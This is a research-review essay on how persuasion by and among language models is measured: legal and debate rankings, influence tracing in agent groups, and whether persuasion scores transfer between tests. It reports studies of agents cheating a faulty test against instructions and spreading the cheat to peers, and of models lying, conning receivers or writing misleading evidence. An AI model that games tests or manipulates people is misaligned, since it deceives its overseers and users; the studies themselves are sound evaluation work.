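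The researchers also compared jurisdictions, assuming that models know more American law than Irish law. If judges respond to legal content, the quality of the argument should matter more where they know the law. Persuadability was lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But with only five cases from each country, the difference could come from the particular cases. The estimates are also noisy, because each pair of advocates had only about 30 trials per country, and with so few trials chance alone would produce a score of about 0.07.

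Some features of an argument helped with one judge and hurt with another. The advocate that made more separate points won 59% of the time when the judge was Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, but only 43% when it was Gemini 3 Pro on its lower reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the points; when two human annotators did the same task, they agreed on just one of 50 texts. With most judges, submissions that opened with a precedent did better. Suttle and Lillis suspect this is because a party with a precedent on its side has a stronger case, not because citing one is persuasive in itself.

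Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same party in the same case. Like the model judges, both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, choosing them in 66% and 59% of comparisons. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The model judges may respond to something lawyers don't value. The graduates are a weak standard, however, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance.

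### Two rankings of the same debaters

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranked 22 debaters in two ways. Thirteen were computer science students. The other nine were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each tested alone, as a team of agents, and as a team that could look up examples of political arguments. The debaters held 192 debates about the role of government in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 were between a person and a model, and 12 were between people.

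The first ranking used formal rules of argument developed by Henry Prakken. Each sentence counts as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding or retracting. A debater wins if its opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts its own. For the second ranking, 3,234 people made 9,702 judgements. In each, they read four-turn excerpts from two different debates and chose the more persuasive of two speakers arguing for the same political side. Robinson and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each set of results.

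The nine model versions took the top nine places in the crowd ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first and four other students made the top ten. The paper's published rankings support only a milder version of its conclusion that models sound persuasive but argue less well by formal standards. Six of the nine model versions fell in the formal ranking, including the crowd's top two, which dropped to 13th and 14th. The other three rose, including Mistral Medium working alone, which climbed from eighth to second. On average, the models fell from fifth place to eighth, while the students rose from 16th to 14th.

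Much of the movement could be chance. The students averaged fewer than five debates each. If each had five debates and an even chance of winning every one, we would expect two or three of the 13 to win at least four. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with an expected 50% for unrelated rankings. With a difference of that size and only 22 debaters, we can't rule out that the rankings are unrelated, or tell how much of the disagreement is real.

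A formal win is also a doubtful measure of logic. The rules specify which replies are allowed, but they don't require a reason to be true or to support the claim. A debater loses only by conceding or retracting, so one that never does either can't lose. In debates between models, each model also judged whether it had conceded. The ranking therefore partly measures how readily the debaters concede, which is a property of receivers more than of speakers.

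Errors in classifying the moves are a further problem. GPT-4o classified them in debates that involved people. On a test of 60 sentences, its F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones, was about 0.6 out of 1. Most of the confusion was between asking why and asking a question, neither of which can end a debate, but the score was still only about 0.75 without those two categories. Mistaking a polite acknowledgement for a concession could decide a debate. The test also did not cover the separate prompts that determined whether a concession applied to the opening claim.

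The crowd ranking's weakness is that raters agreed little with one another, scoring 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The average can still be useful because each debater's rating rests on 882 judgements, but the raters kept seeing excerpts from the same few student debates, so the ratings are less certain than that number suggests. Rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all closely matched the overall one, partly because the overall ranking includes their judgements. Even if the average is stable, raters may have been responding to the models' polished writing.

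The two rankings were based on different material as well as different standards of persuasion. The raters saw four turns and compared speakers who had faced different opponents, while the formal result depended on the whole debate. To isolate the effect of the standard, the raters and an independent adjudicator would have to judge the same complete debates.

### What carries over to factual questions

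Contested questions can show how readily a receiver yields, and which of two speakers moves it further when neither has the advantage of being right. In signal detection terms, they give information about the criterion, c, but not about discrimination, d′, which compares responses to right and wrong arguments. Two speakers could therefore be equally persuasive about politics even if one mostly corrects errors on factual questions and the other mostly spreads them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) call distinguishing beneficial from harmful influence a central challenge. On a question with no right answer, that distinction has to rest on something other than correctness.

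Flip rates on contested questions also can't substitute for flip rates on factual ones. Zhao and colleagues found that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on factual questions, but the two tasks differed in difficulty. An opinion flip required the receiver to move only one step, to or from a neutral position, while a factual flip required it to abandon a right answer for a particular wrong one. A receiver answering at random would have picked the target answer a third of the time on opinions and a quarter of the time on facts. The difference in flip rates therefore doesn't show that receivers yield more because a question has no right answer.

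The ranking of speakers might carry over to factual questions better than the flip rates, but this probably depends on the receiver. A receiver that can check a claim should be harder to persuade with fluent writing alone. Other receivers respond to superficial features even on factual questions, as Qwen2.5-7B did to meaningless padding. For these receivers, rankings on the two kinds of question could agree because the same superficial features work on both.

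There is little reason to assume that rankings carry over between contested and factual questions. Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.25 among eight persuasion tests that covered both kinds of claim. A direct comparison would use the same speakers and receivers on both kinds of question, require the same size of change, and match the questions by how strongly each receiver leaned before reading any argument.

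## How is influence traced when many agents talk at once?

When a model changes its answer after reading one message, a no-peer control is enough to estimate the message's effect. In a group, an agent may read a dozen messages before it answers again, and the same control shows only their combined effect. To attribute a change to one speaker, researchers have to distinguish agreement (two agents give the same answer), exposure (one agent had read the other's message) and caused change (the agent that read the message would have answered differently without it).

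Suppose a user asks agents A and B when a bridge opened. A looks it up in an online encyclopedia and posts "1932". B, whose first guess was 1930, reads A's post, then checks the same encyclopedia page and switches to 1932. The agents now agree, but B would have found the page and changed its answer even without A's post. Training data can also act as a common source, even when no agent looks anything up.

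### Influence inferred from the transcript

Some measures use only what the agents wrote. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, have each agent state its position on a five-point scale in every round. Agent a earns credit whenever another agent, b, moves closer to the position that a held in the previous round:

influence of a = Σ q × [1 if b moved closer to a's previous position, otherwise 0].

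The sum covers all other agents and rounds. The term q is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well agent b justified its answer. On multiple-choice questions, agent a gets credit when agent b adopts a's previous answer.

In the bridge example, A would get credit for B's change. If a third agent had also posted 1932, it and A would each get full credit for that change. Accuracy distorts this score too. Suppose A and B answer two-option questions repeatedly without reading each other's answers. Each time, A has an 80% chance of being right and B has a 60% chance, regardless of their earlier answers. B will switch to A's previous answer in 24% of rounds, and A will switch to B's in 16%. If all the justifications are equally good, A gets 60% of the influence, even though neither agent influenced the other.

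Pitre and colleagues designed the score to flag debates that one agent dominates, and they report that their measures of the debate process matched human judgments better than consensus did. To use the score to measure how much change an agent causes, a researcher would have to subtract the credit agents earn in a run without messages.

A more elaborate approach asks how much one speaker's words help to predict another's. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, call their version semantic transfer entropy. For a source Y and a target X, it is

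STE(Y→X) = average of [log p(X's next message | all earlier messages) − log p(X's next message | all earlier messages except Y's)].

A language model computes the probability of X's next message twice, once normally and once with the connections from that message back to Y's messages blocked. The difference in log probability, in bits per token, is the information Y's messages add.

Goodall and colleagues applied this to 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The flow from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction, and was the larger of the two in 98% of conversations. The size of the flow did not predict whether the persuadee donated. A one-standard-deviation increase in flow changed the log-odds of a donation by −0.028 (p = 0.84). The margin of error ranges from 26% lower odds to 27% higher, so a modest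 link is possible.

This is probably because the measure detects predictability rather than agreement. A request for money makes both "no, thank you" and "yes, of course" easier to predict. The persuader also sets the topic and asks most of the questions, which would produce an imbalance however the conversation ends. In counselling sessions, Goodall and colleagues found more flow from therapist to client when the therapy was poor (1.62 bits per token) than when it was good (0.76).

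They also warn that the measure supports causal claims only if nothing unobserved influences both speakers. Two agents that quote the same encyclopedia page violate that condition. In a group, if C has repeated A's argument, blocking A's messages leaves C's copy visible, so A may get little credit for an argument it started.

### Shared errors and effective voters

The errors that models share can make them agree without any contact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on standard tests. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have not disclosed any link between them. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated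 at 0.74 to 0.82. (An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so part of that correlation comes from surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen.)

Such similarities can be mistaken for influence when the models do talk. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studies agents that judge one another's output. In a control, every agent had the same neutral prompt. The results indicated that most of the apparent contagion came from the leanings of the model they shared, not from preferences written into prompts.

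One way to express this dependence is as an effective number of independent voters. If the correctness of any two of N agents correlates at ρ, then

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the share of agents that are right. For N agents with accuracy p, that variance is p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ], and N_eff is the number of independent agents whose share would have the same variance. Three agents count as three independent agents when ρ is 0, as 1.5 when ρ is 0.5, and as one when ρ is 1.

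A low N_eff doesn't show that agents influenced one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judge models from seven families amounted to two effective votes, even though each classified the items separately. To measure the part due to communication, Batra and colleagues compared debate with reflection, a control without peers. The table covers questions on which the copies initially disagreed, and the correlations are calculated from the formula.

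| After twelve rounds | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Effective voters | 1.02 to 1.07 | 1.70 to 2.10 |
| Implied correlation between agents | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Groups in full agreement | 94% to 99% | about 36% |

In the main three-round runs, unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.6 for Gemma-4-E4B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet debate raised group accuracy, compared with a vote on the first answers, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. The harm was mainly that agreement became a less reliable sign of a correct answer, because a dissenting agent that might have alerted a user to a mistake was more likely to have joined the others.

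Among these groups, when two copies initially agreed against a third and all three ended in agreement, 73% to 83% settled on the original majority's answer. N_eff can't distinguish this from one agent winning over the other two, since it would be equally low in both cases.

N_eff is also an unreliable guide to how much a group gains from voting, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time, and the agents all copy one answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between agents is 0.5, so N_eff cannot exceed 2, and two independent voters with 60% accuracy gain nothing by voting. Yet the majority in a large group would be right on 60% of the copied questions and nearly all of the others, or about 80% overall.

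### Persuading well and disagreeing often

An agent can change many answers in a group without being especially persuasive, by disagreeing more often. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three members of a group a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. None of the agents had instructions to deceive. Each group consisted of three copies of the same model, either Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

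Debate was compared with a majority vote among three copies of the model that answered separately, with the same number having read the false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on questions of moral judgment it was 7 to 12 points less accurate for all three models. The debating group did much better than the misinformed agent would have done alone, but the other two agents would have outvoted it even without debate. When most of the group had read the false passage, debate improved accuracy by up to 24 points.

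To see whether the misinformed agent was unusually persuasive, Becker and colleagues counted how many of the uninformed agents that disagreed with it held its answer one turn later. They did the same for uninformed agents that disagreed with an uninformed peer. The ranges below cover the different models and tasks.

| Source of the answer | Misinformed agent | Uninformed peer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a given agent at first | 50% to 93% | 7% to 39% |
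| Switches to its answer, per debate | 0.17 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The misinformed agent persuaded more agents in total because it had more disagreements, not because it won a larger share of them. Between the first and second turns, agents adopted its answer less often than a dissenting peer's in all nine combinations of model and task, and the difference was clear in seven. Between the second and third turns, neither was adopted more often. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the dissenting peers were usually right, so the misinformed agent may have argued just as well for a worse answer.

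Speaking order also mattered. Agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of disagreements when it spoke last and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. Some of that gap may come from selection. If later speakers had read the misinformed agent's message before answering, any that it persuaded right away would not have been counted as disagreeing.

### Records of who saw what

In larger networks, different agents read different messages, so researchers need to record which agent read which message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated small social networks in which agents could post, comment, repost and follow one another. In each run, one agent was assigned to argue for a policy statement, such as a carbon tax, and in half of the runs another was assigned to argue against it. The other agents had no such goal. The study tested every combination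 of 55 statements, four models and five network layouts with 18 to 42 agents, twice with an opposing agent and twice without, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

After every round, the experimenters asked each ordinary agent how far it agreed with the statement, separately from anything it posted. They converted the probabilities of the seven possible replies into a belief score from 0 to 1. The separate question was necessary because agents announced a change of mind in only 0.18% of their messages.

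The exposure record listed the author and reader of every item and the path by which it arrived. This made it possible to count direct exposures, in which an agent saw a persuader's own message, separately from relays, in which it saw the persuader's content through another agent that currently leaned the same way. All ordinary agents in a round acted on the same frozen copy of the network, so no message could pass through two of them within one round. A regression then estimated the change in belief that went with each additional exposure:

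change in belief = α + Σ (effect of channel c × exposures through channel c) + error.

With two competing persuaders, the estimates were as follows. A positive number means movement towards the statement.

| Change in belief per exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter, direct | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Opponent, direct | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
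| Supporter, relayed | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Opponent, relayed | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

An agent saw about 50 direct messages from each side during a run. If every exposure had the same effect, the supporter's messages would add up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26 and the opponent's to a fall of 0.22 to 0.32. The opponent's relayed content would cause a further fall of 0.015 to 0.053.

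The study acknowledges that these are associations, because the experimenters didn't randomise who saw what. An agent that is already changing its mind may follow or reply to different agents and so change what it sees next. The direct effects kept their signs under increasingly strict statistical controls. The evidence for relays is weaker, because the effect of the opponent's relayed content lost significance after controls for network and topic, then regained it when the regression also included the agent's previous belief.

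In the runs with a single persuader, more than half of the GPT-4o agents ended up in favour of the statement after a clear rise in belief, yet the exposure regression estimated that each exposure had almost no effect. The regression may have missed the persuader's influence. The persuader was the most-followed agent in the network, so perhaps nearly every agent saw its messages and there was too little variation in exposure to reveal their effect. Or the agents may have drifted towards agreement for other reasons, which a run without a persuader could have tested. Drift is plausible because average beliefs in the runs with two persuaders ended close to the view that the model gave with no network, so the agents may each have been returning to the same default opinion.

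The effect of network layout is hard to interpret for a similar reason. With one persuader, belief rose clearly in 22% to 52% of agents in the densest network, depending on the model, and in 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. The experimenters had set each agent's starting belief by its closeness to the persuader, so nearly everyone in the densest network already agreed and their belief had less room to rise. That may explain the difference, though the study suggests that messages among peers weakened the persuader's influence.

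When agents choose whom to follow, neighbours can also be similar before any influence occurs. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) tracked over many weeks how masculine or feminine agents' language was. Agents first gathered among similar neighbours, and evidence that neighbours influenced one another appeared only between weeks 33 and 48. That evidence held up with instrumental variables, a method that uses only changes in neighbours' behaviour whose causes should not affect the agent in any other way. Deciding whether a source of variation meets that condition always takes some judgment.

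### Setting the exposure

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, and Vaid controlled how many of these were cheats marked as accepted. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Shared training can't explain the increase, since the same model took part in both conditions, and neither can the choice of neighbours. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

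Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation because most of the exposure came from agents that started cheating during the run. A problem that leads many agents to cheat will also give many agents a cheating neighbour.

Even when a peer's message clearly caused an agent to change its behavior, the agent may not have been persuaded. The teammate's cheat contained working code, so an agent might have copied the method without being convinced that cheating was acceptable. Vaid partly separated these explanations by keeping the code and adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so apparent approval accounted for some of the effect, but most agents still copied the cheat.

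## Does a persuasion score from one task predict the score on another?

A developer might run one persuasion test before releasing a model and treat the score as evidence about conversations the test didn't cover. That works only if the score transfers, meaning that it predicts how the model would score under other conditions. These could be a different task, the same task with a different receiver or judge, or an ordinary discussion in which nobody has told the model to persuade anyone.

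Success rates transfer poorly between tasks. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) compared four persuasion benchmarks, with DeepSeek writing all the messages using three methods. When DeepSeek was also the receiver and judge, the best method succeeded in 37% of conversations on one benchmark and in 89% to 100% on the other three. The ranking of the methods was more consistent. The same method came first on all four benchmarks, both with DeepSeek as receiver and judge and with GPT-5 nano in those roles. On one benchmark, though, the methods were hard to tell apart, because all three succeeded at least 98% of the time with DeepSeek as receiver. Because some tests are harder than others, it is more useful to compare how they rank models than to compare success rates.

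### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on one test, and the same models finish second, fourth, first, fifth and third on another. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The two tests put four of the ten pairs of models in opposite orders.

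A low correlation may mean that the tests measure different things, or only that one of them is noisy. Split-half reliability helps to tell these apart. The researcher divides a test's items at random into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts the correlation r upwards:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

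If the halves correlate at 0.70, the whole test has a reliability of 0.82.

Noise in either test pulls down the correlation between them. To estimate what it would be without noise, the researcher divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected ρ = observed ρ / √(reliability of a × reliability of b).

For tests with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.90, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.86, or 0.29. The correction would be much larger for less reliable tests. If both reliabilities were 0.36, the same 0.25 would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.7, a value researchers often use as a reference point for two measures of the same thing.

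A reliable test can still be biased. If a judge always scores longer answers higher, for example, both halves of the test will favour the same long-winded models.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on the same fifteen models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. GPT-4.1-mini was the receiver in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. Using the same receiver and judge should have made the tests' rankings of the models more alike.

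Five of the tests involve rational persuasion, which openly appeals to the receiver's reasoning, and the other four require manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking follows a measure of general ability.

| Test | What the speaker has to do | What the score measures | Reliability | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
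| *Rational persuasion* | | | | |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Change in the receiver's rating | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Wins against a reference text by GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgments | 0.99 | 0.58 |
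| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant receiver into something harmless | Judge's rating of the attempt | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| *Manipulation* | | | | |
| MakeMeSay | Get the receiver to say a codeword without noticing | Share of games won | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the receiver into donating money | Dollars donated | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Share of receivers giving that answer | 0.98 | −0.57 |
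| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer against two other agents | Shift in the other agents' answers | 0.74 | – |

Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Mislead Debate's reliability was below the usual standard of 0.80, so Dementaviciute and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis. A limit of 512 tokens per message, tighter than in the original study, seems to have caused much of the problem. When they regenerated the answers without the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.21. Removing the limit changed the ranking about as much as switching to a different persuasion test would have.

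Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25. Two tests with this correlation rank about 42% of model pairs in opposite orders, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues corrected for noise, using the low end of each reliability estimate to make the correction as large as possible, but the average rose only to 0.29. No two tests correlated above 0.73.

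The choice of models adds more uncertainty than the noise in the tests does. With that uncertainty included, the average could be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.50, and even 0.50 would be too low for tests meant to measure a single trait.

Most of the agreement between tests came from the weaker models, since the smallest ones scored near the bottom on nearly all the tests. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, and 0.00 among the five frontier models that they accessed through providers' interfaces. This is worrying because regulators care most about frontier models, but five models is a very small sample. One of them, Claude-Fable-5.1, was in the top two on four of the five rational-persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests, which alone would lower the average. Noise may also matter more within this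 group than the reliabilities suggest, because those were calculated across all fifteen models. A test that easily separates Llama-3.2-3B from GPT-5.6-Sol may not reliably separate GPT-5.6-Sol from Kimi-K2.6.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The rational-persuasion tests correlated with one another at 0.56 on average. The three manipulation tests correlated at 0.03 with one another and at 0.06 with the rest. A model's success at defending political claims may therefore help predict how well it argues for eating less meat, but not how well it cons someone.

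The evidence for this division is only suggestive. There are 56 ways to split eight tests into groups of five and three, and the reported p-value of 0.036 means that only two of those splits, including the real one, produced a gap this large. But Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and the best of eighteen can have a low p-value by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.39.

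What a test asks the speaker to do seemed to matter more than how the test measures persuasion. Tests that score the same kind of outcome (a belief, an argument or an action) correlated at 0.13, compared with 0.30 for tests that score different kinds. If this pattern is real, a developer who wants to know about fraud can't rely on an opinion test just because it and a fraud test both record whether the receiver gave in.

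These results apply only to the adapted tests, which used a common receiver. In the published versions of Reduce Meat, False Claim and Mislead Debate, each model acted as its own receiver. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), the study behind False Claim, defines a speaker's skill as its success rate and a listener's resistance as one minus that same rate. Switching to a common receiver separated skill from resistance, but the original rankings might have agreed with one another more or less than the adapted ones did.

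### Is general ability part of persuasion?

Two persuasion tests may agree only because more capable models score higher on both. To check for this, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models two standard exams, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning and IFEval for following instructions, and averaged the results into an ability score. The model ranking on Subjective Opinion was closer to the ranking by ability than to the ranking on any other persuasion test. On False Claim, more capable models tended to do worse.

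Scores on the five rational persuasion tests had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the exam-based ability score and 0.56 with one another. A model's exam results might therefore predict its score on a new rational persuasion test just as well as its scores on the existing ones would.

A partial correlation estimates how similar two rankings would be if the models didn't differ in ability. For tests a and b and ability c,

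partial ρ = (ρ_ab − ρ_ac × ρ_bc) / √((1 − ρ_ac²)(1 − ρ_bc²)).

Averaged over all pairs of tests, persuasion scores correlate at 0.25, and removing the effect of ability lowers this to 0.15. That drop is bigger than a random ordering of the models would usually cause (p = 0.01). Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, for example, correlate at 0.56. Their correlations with ability are 0.90 and 0.63, and multiplying these gives 0.57, so ability alone would account for all of the agreement. The published partial correlation, which controls for ability, is −0.01. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, however, removing ability raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39.

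Whether to remove the effect of ability from persuasion scores depends on why more capable models score higher. They may simply be better at staying on topic and completing the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues point to a large study with human participants in which most of the persuasive advantage of larger models disappeared after the researchers adjusted for such basics. If that explains the higher scores, removing the effect of ability gives a cleaner measure of persuasive skill.

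But a more capable model's arguments may also include more relevant facts and address more objections. Ability is then part of what makes the model persuasive, so adjusting scores for ability removes some of what the test was supposed to measure. A model that is more persuasive than its exam results would predict won't necessarily convince many receivers.

Adjusting for general ability also partly removes the effect of declining on False Claim scores, because more capable models were more likely to decline that task (the correlation was 0.76). The correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat may have risen from −0.11 to 0.39 only because the adjustment reduced the penalty for declining. The increase therefore doesn't show that the two tasks share a skill unrelated to general ability.

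The unadjusted score makes more sense for predicting a model's influence, because the model will bring its general ability to any discussion. The adjusted correlations are useful for checking whether a persuasion test measures anything that an ordinary exam doesn't, but they can't show how much of ability is persuasive skill. The ability score comes from only two exams, so the remaining 0.15 might still reflect abilities that neither exam covers.

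### Ability and willingness

A model can fail to persuade because it argues badly or because it declines to argue. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. When they excluded refusals and empty replies, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from removing one score, the zero that Claude-Fable-5.1 received for refusing to play MakeMeSay at all.

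That analysis counted only direct refusals. On False Claim, models also declined indirectly, as GPT-5.6-Sol did by correcting claims instead of supporting them. With both kinds counted, the share of paragraphs in which a model declined ranged from 12% (EXAONE-4.0.1-32B) to 84% (Claude-Fable-5.1). Models that declined more often tended to score lower (ρ = −0.81).

The effect on scores is easy to calculate. If a model declines a share d of its attempts, succeeds at a rate s on the others, and never succeeds when it declines, then

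score = (1 − d) × s.

As noted earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol declined 64% of the time and succeeded in 91% of its attempts, which gives it a score of about 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and succeeded at the median rate of 63% would score 55%. The second model would appear much more persuasive, even though it succeeds less often when it tries.

Scoring only the paragraphs that supported the false claim raised False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. The original False Claim study had also found that capable models scored low, and it attributed this to alignment, the training meant to make models behave well. The new analysis supports that explanation. A low score on this kind of test can reflect better safeguards, and is not evidence that the model is unable to manipulate people.

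The 91% may still overstate GPT-5.6-Sol's ability, because the model might have declined the most absurd claims and argued only for the more plausible ones. But its success rate across all the claims would fall below 63% only if it would have succeeded on fewer than about 47% of those it declined. It would be fairer to compare models only on the claims they all agreed to defend. Developers could also test a model before its final safety training, when it is less likely to decline.

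*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selection of this kind can matter. In its experiment, one model had to approve or reject requests involving data protection, computer code or research methods, while another tried to win approval for requests that deserved rejection. The researchers estimated the effect of telling the persuading model to use a method, whether or not it obeyed, and separately estimated the effect in runs where it tried the method and followed the rules.

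| Method | Effect of the instruction | Effect when the speaker tried |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +18.9 points | +17.7 points |
| Coercion | +5.7 points | +15.0 points |

The two estimates are close for persuasion, which few models refused. They are far apart for coercion, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs.

Neither column is a clean measure of ability. The first includes willingness, while the second compares runs that the speaker's own behaviour selected. Smith and colleagues therefore added a third estimate, which starts from the effect of the instruction and scales it up for speakers that ignored it:

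effect of trying = (change in approval rate due to the instruction) / (change in attempt rate due to the instruction).

If an instruction raises approvals by 6 percentage points and attempts by 60, the estimated effect of trying is 6 / 0.6, or 10 points. This method gave 20.4 points for persuasion, against 18.0 for a comparable analysis of willing runs. For coercion it gave 9.5 against 13.1, so the analysis of willing runs probably overstated the effect of coercion. The method assumes that the instruction affects approval only by producing attempts. Smith and colleagues found that this was only partly true, and they put the effect of coercion at about 6 points after allowing for the instruction's other effects. All the estimates are also somewhat inflated because speakers with the instruction could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

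The instructions in this experiment forbade fabrication, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim. The effect was about the same when those runs were excluded, but a developer who wants to know how persuasive honest argument is still needs to check whether the speaker stayed honest.

### Does a tendency to manipulate carry over?

Some studies directly measure models' willingness to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) counted how often models attempted persuasion on harmful topics, whether or not it worked, so this kind of test can identify a dangerous tendency even in a model that persuades nobody. Many models tried to persuade a simulated user even on topics where they always refused direct requests for help.

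In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) examined whether a model's tendency to manipulate carries over from one task to another. They ranked six models in each of five situations by how much the models manipulated when the prompt permitted it. The average correlation between the rankings for two situations was 0.055. Four of the ten pairs had negative correlations, as low as −0.60, and none of the ten was above 0.55. They concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

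This is weaker evidence about persuasive skill than the similar figures from Dementaviciute and colleagues might suggest, because the five situations measured quite different things:

| Situation | What counted as manipulation |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much one values a shared resource |
| Sales | Giving false or misleading answers about a product |
| Village | Keeping tokens instead of adding them to a common pool |
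| Committee | Privately overrating a favoured candidate |
| Debate | Shifting jurors' beliefs towards a false claim |

Only the debate measured how well a model changed people's minds. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales, but that compares how far a model moved jurors with how often it misled a buyer, and a skilled debater could well be an honest seller. There were also only six models, and unrelated rankings of so few will often have a correlation as far from zero as 0.45.

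The order of the models can change within a single task too. When Zaman and colleagues set the penalty for lying in the bargaining game so high that a model could never gain from it, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B lied about as often as before. A ranking based only on the high-penalty games would probably show Llama as the most frequent liar, even though its lying rate over all the games was the lowest of the six. Any claim about how manipulative a model is, even in one task, therefore has to specify the incentives.

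How often a model manipulates is also a poor guide to whether it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers recorded its manipulative tactics and any change in what people believed or did. The model was not consistently more successful when it manipulated more often. Because the study tested only one model, it can't show whether models that manipulate more also succeed more, but it is a good reason to measure manipulation and success separately.

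### Other receivers and judges

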